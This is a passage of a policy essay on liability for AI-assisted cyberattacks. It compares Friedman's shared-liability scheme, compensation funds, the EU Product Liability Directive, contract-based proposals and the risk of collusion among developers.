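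Friedman wants developers to watch one another. At present, A may benefit when a careless rival suffers a disaster. Under his scheme A would have to help pay for it, which would give A a reason to share its safety tools with B, to press B to accept outside audits, or to form a mutual insurance pool that charges careless members more. Many large American law firms insure one another in this way. The scheme would also make the no-difference argument less attractive financially. If attackers whom A refused went to B and caused a catastrophe that B could not afford, A would still pay part of the bill, so it would want B's safeguards to improve as well as its own.

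A developer might take more risks if it expected others to pay. Friedman's main answer is that the others would pay only after the developer had exhausted its own resources. He also considers having them pay sooner, in case the failing developer is about to make an important safety breakthrough or might sell its assets to a less scrupulous buyer. Those earlier payments could be loans to the developer.

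The weak point is how risk is measured. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman suggests a formula based on inputs such as computing power and revenue, much as American regulators use financial measures to set banks' deposit insurance contributions. These figures are fairly easy to obtain, but they are a poor guide to a developer's safeguards. Suppose the shares follow revenue, and revenue is proportional to usage in the earlier example. If A caused the catastrophe, B would pay three times as much as C, whereas with the risk-weighted shares C would pay more than three times as much as B.

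Friedman's scheme also applies only after a court has found someone liable. It helps when the liable developer is known but can't pay, but a company that cannot identify the model does not know which developer to sue. Because the scheme covers only catastrophes, it would not help the ordinary victim of a $4 million attack.

A compensation fund could help both kinds of victim, since developers would pay in before anyone was harmed. Hilbert mentions two American precedents. A tax on each vaccine dose pays for a fund that compensates people with certain injuries, and nuclear operators must contribute to a common insurance pool. The vaccine fund makes about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. Hilbert thinks such funds should supplement liability for fault, not replace it. He also points to American environmental law,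 which makes businesses that helped contaminate a site contribute to its clean-up and puts the burden on them to show that they owe less.

An AI fund might require the company to prove only that an attacker had probably used an AI model, not whose model it was. If the fund needed $320 million a year and collected it according to the risk-weighted shares, A and B would each pay $60 million and C would pay $200 million. C could reduce its payment by improving its safeguards. But if C gives its model away, it may have no income to pay the levy, and the levy might stop it from publishing the model. Contributions paid in advance would protect victims if C later went bankrupt, but the fund's administrators would still have to estimate the risk from suppliers that never paid in.

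Weil objects to following the nuclear precedent closely. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear operators to buy insurance but capped their liability, which left the public to bear the largest losses. He argues that this arrangement makes sense if the main aim is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent disasters. Engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI system will be safe however capable it becomes, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil suggests a different kind of fund, which would spend part of any punitive damages on AI safety.

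### The European Union's directive

Unlike the American proposals, the EU's rules are already law. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must prove the defect, the damage, and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules, although a substantial update after that date may bring an older product under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

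If two or more businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable. If both A's and B's models were defective and both contributed to an attack, she could collect the full amount from either. A business owes her the same amount even if a third party, such as the attacker, also helped to cause the damage. But each business must first be liable for its own product, so B is not liable merely because its model was available.

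The directive also makes claims easier to prove. If a product was defective and such defects typically cause the kind of damage that occurred, a court must presume that the defect caused the damage. A court must also presume defectiveness, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. If a defendant fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that its product was defective.

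Defendants can rebut these presumptions. The directive does not define causation, so whether A could rebut them by showing that the attacker would otherwise have used B may depend on national law. The presumptions are also of limited use when the victim does not know which model the attacker used. They link a particular product's defect to the damage, and a victim who thinks three models are equally likely to be responsible will struggle to show that any one of them probably was.

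The company whose records the attacker wiped could not use the directive, because it compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. An individual who lost her family photographs in the same attack could claim, but she might fail if the model was free and open-source and its developer had supplied it outside any commercial activity. The parties could dispute whether that exception covers a company that gives away its weights to attract customers to its other services. Ramakrishnan sees a similar uncertainty in American product liability law, which applies to commercial distribution.

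Foreign developers pose less of a problem under these rules than under ordinary tort law. Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape* explains that a victim who cannot turn to the manufacturer can turn to an importer, then an authorised representative, a fulfilment service provider and finally a distributor, so that she has someone in the EU to sue. This works well for a physical product that passes through a warehouse, but when an attacker downloads weights directly from a foreign website, there may be no obvious importer.

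Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. According to Jones Day, only Hungary had done so as of June, while ten other states, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, had published drafts. States generally may not adopt stricter or weaker rules than the directive's, but the drafts interpreted it in different ways, so a victim's chances of compensation could vary between countries.

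National law on fault still applies to the company. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). The debate has since revived. For *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new approach. In October, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were divided over whether to bring such rules back.

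### Cost, fairness and collusion

Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, argues that software has driven American growth for two decades partly because its makers have rarely faced tort claims, and that wide liability could halt that growth. He would rather have developers and business customers divide the risks by contract, with AI systems negotiating the terms. In return, developers would be shielded from tort claims. One reader objected that contracts don't settle what a careless developer owes to an injured stranger. The company in our example is such a stranger, since it has no contract with A. Ball suggests that the contracts could provide for outsiders, but an attacker who downloads a model has little reason to honour them.

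Weil answers the objection about cost by arguing that strict liability discourages a release only when its risks exceed its benefits. If a model benefits people who never pay for it, he would have governments subsidise those benefits instead of excusing the developer from liability for the harm. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because courts can weigh such benefits when deciding whether a release was reasonable. He also worries that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for dangers, because a worrying test result can become evidence against them. Risk-weighted shares could worsen this problem if courts took failure rates from a developer's own tests, so there is good reason to use independent tests.

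Careful developers have a stronger complaint about schemes that charge them for other people's models. Joint and several liability could make A pay for all of C's failures just because A has money. Even under risk-weighted shares, A would pay for attacks that got past excellent safeguards. If A had taken all reasonable care, it would owe nothing in negligence. The victim might then be unable to sue B and C either, because the American approach to unidentified sources usually requires her to show that every possible source was at fault. Strict liability or a fund would avoid that result, but would make A pay for risks it could not reasonably have removed.

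Schemes that encourage rivals to monitor one another also create opportunities for collusion. Developers that share the cost of disasters would have good reason to discuss safeguards and release dates, and perhaps to keep a reckless competitor out. They might also agree on a standard that suits them but protects the public poorly, or call a small open-weight developer dangerous because its free model competes with theirs. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably be legal under American antitrust law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. A broad exemption would also protect harmful agreements, but a narrower one could cover shared tests, safety tools and reports of misuse while leaving agreements about prices or market entry open to challenge. Agreements to delay a release would be the hardest to classify, because a delay can both give defenders time to prepare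 and reduce competition between developers.
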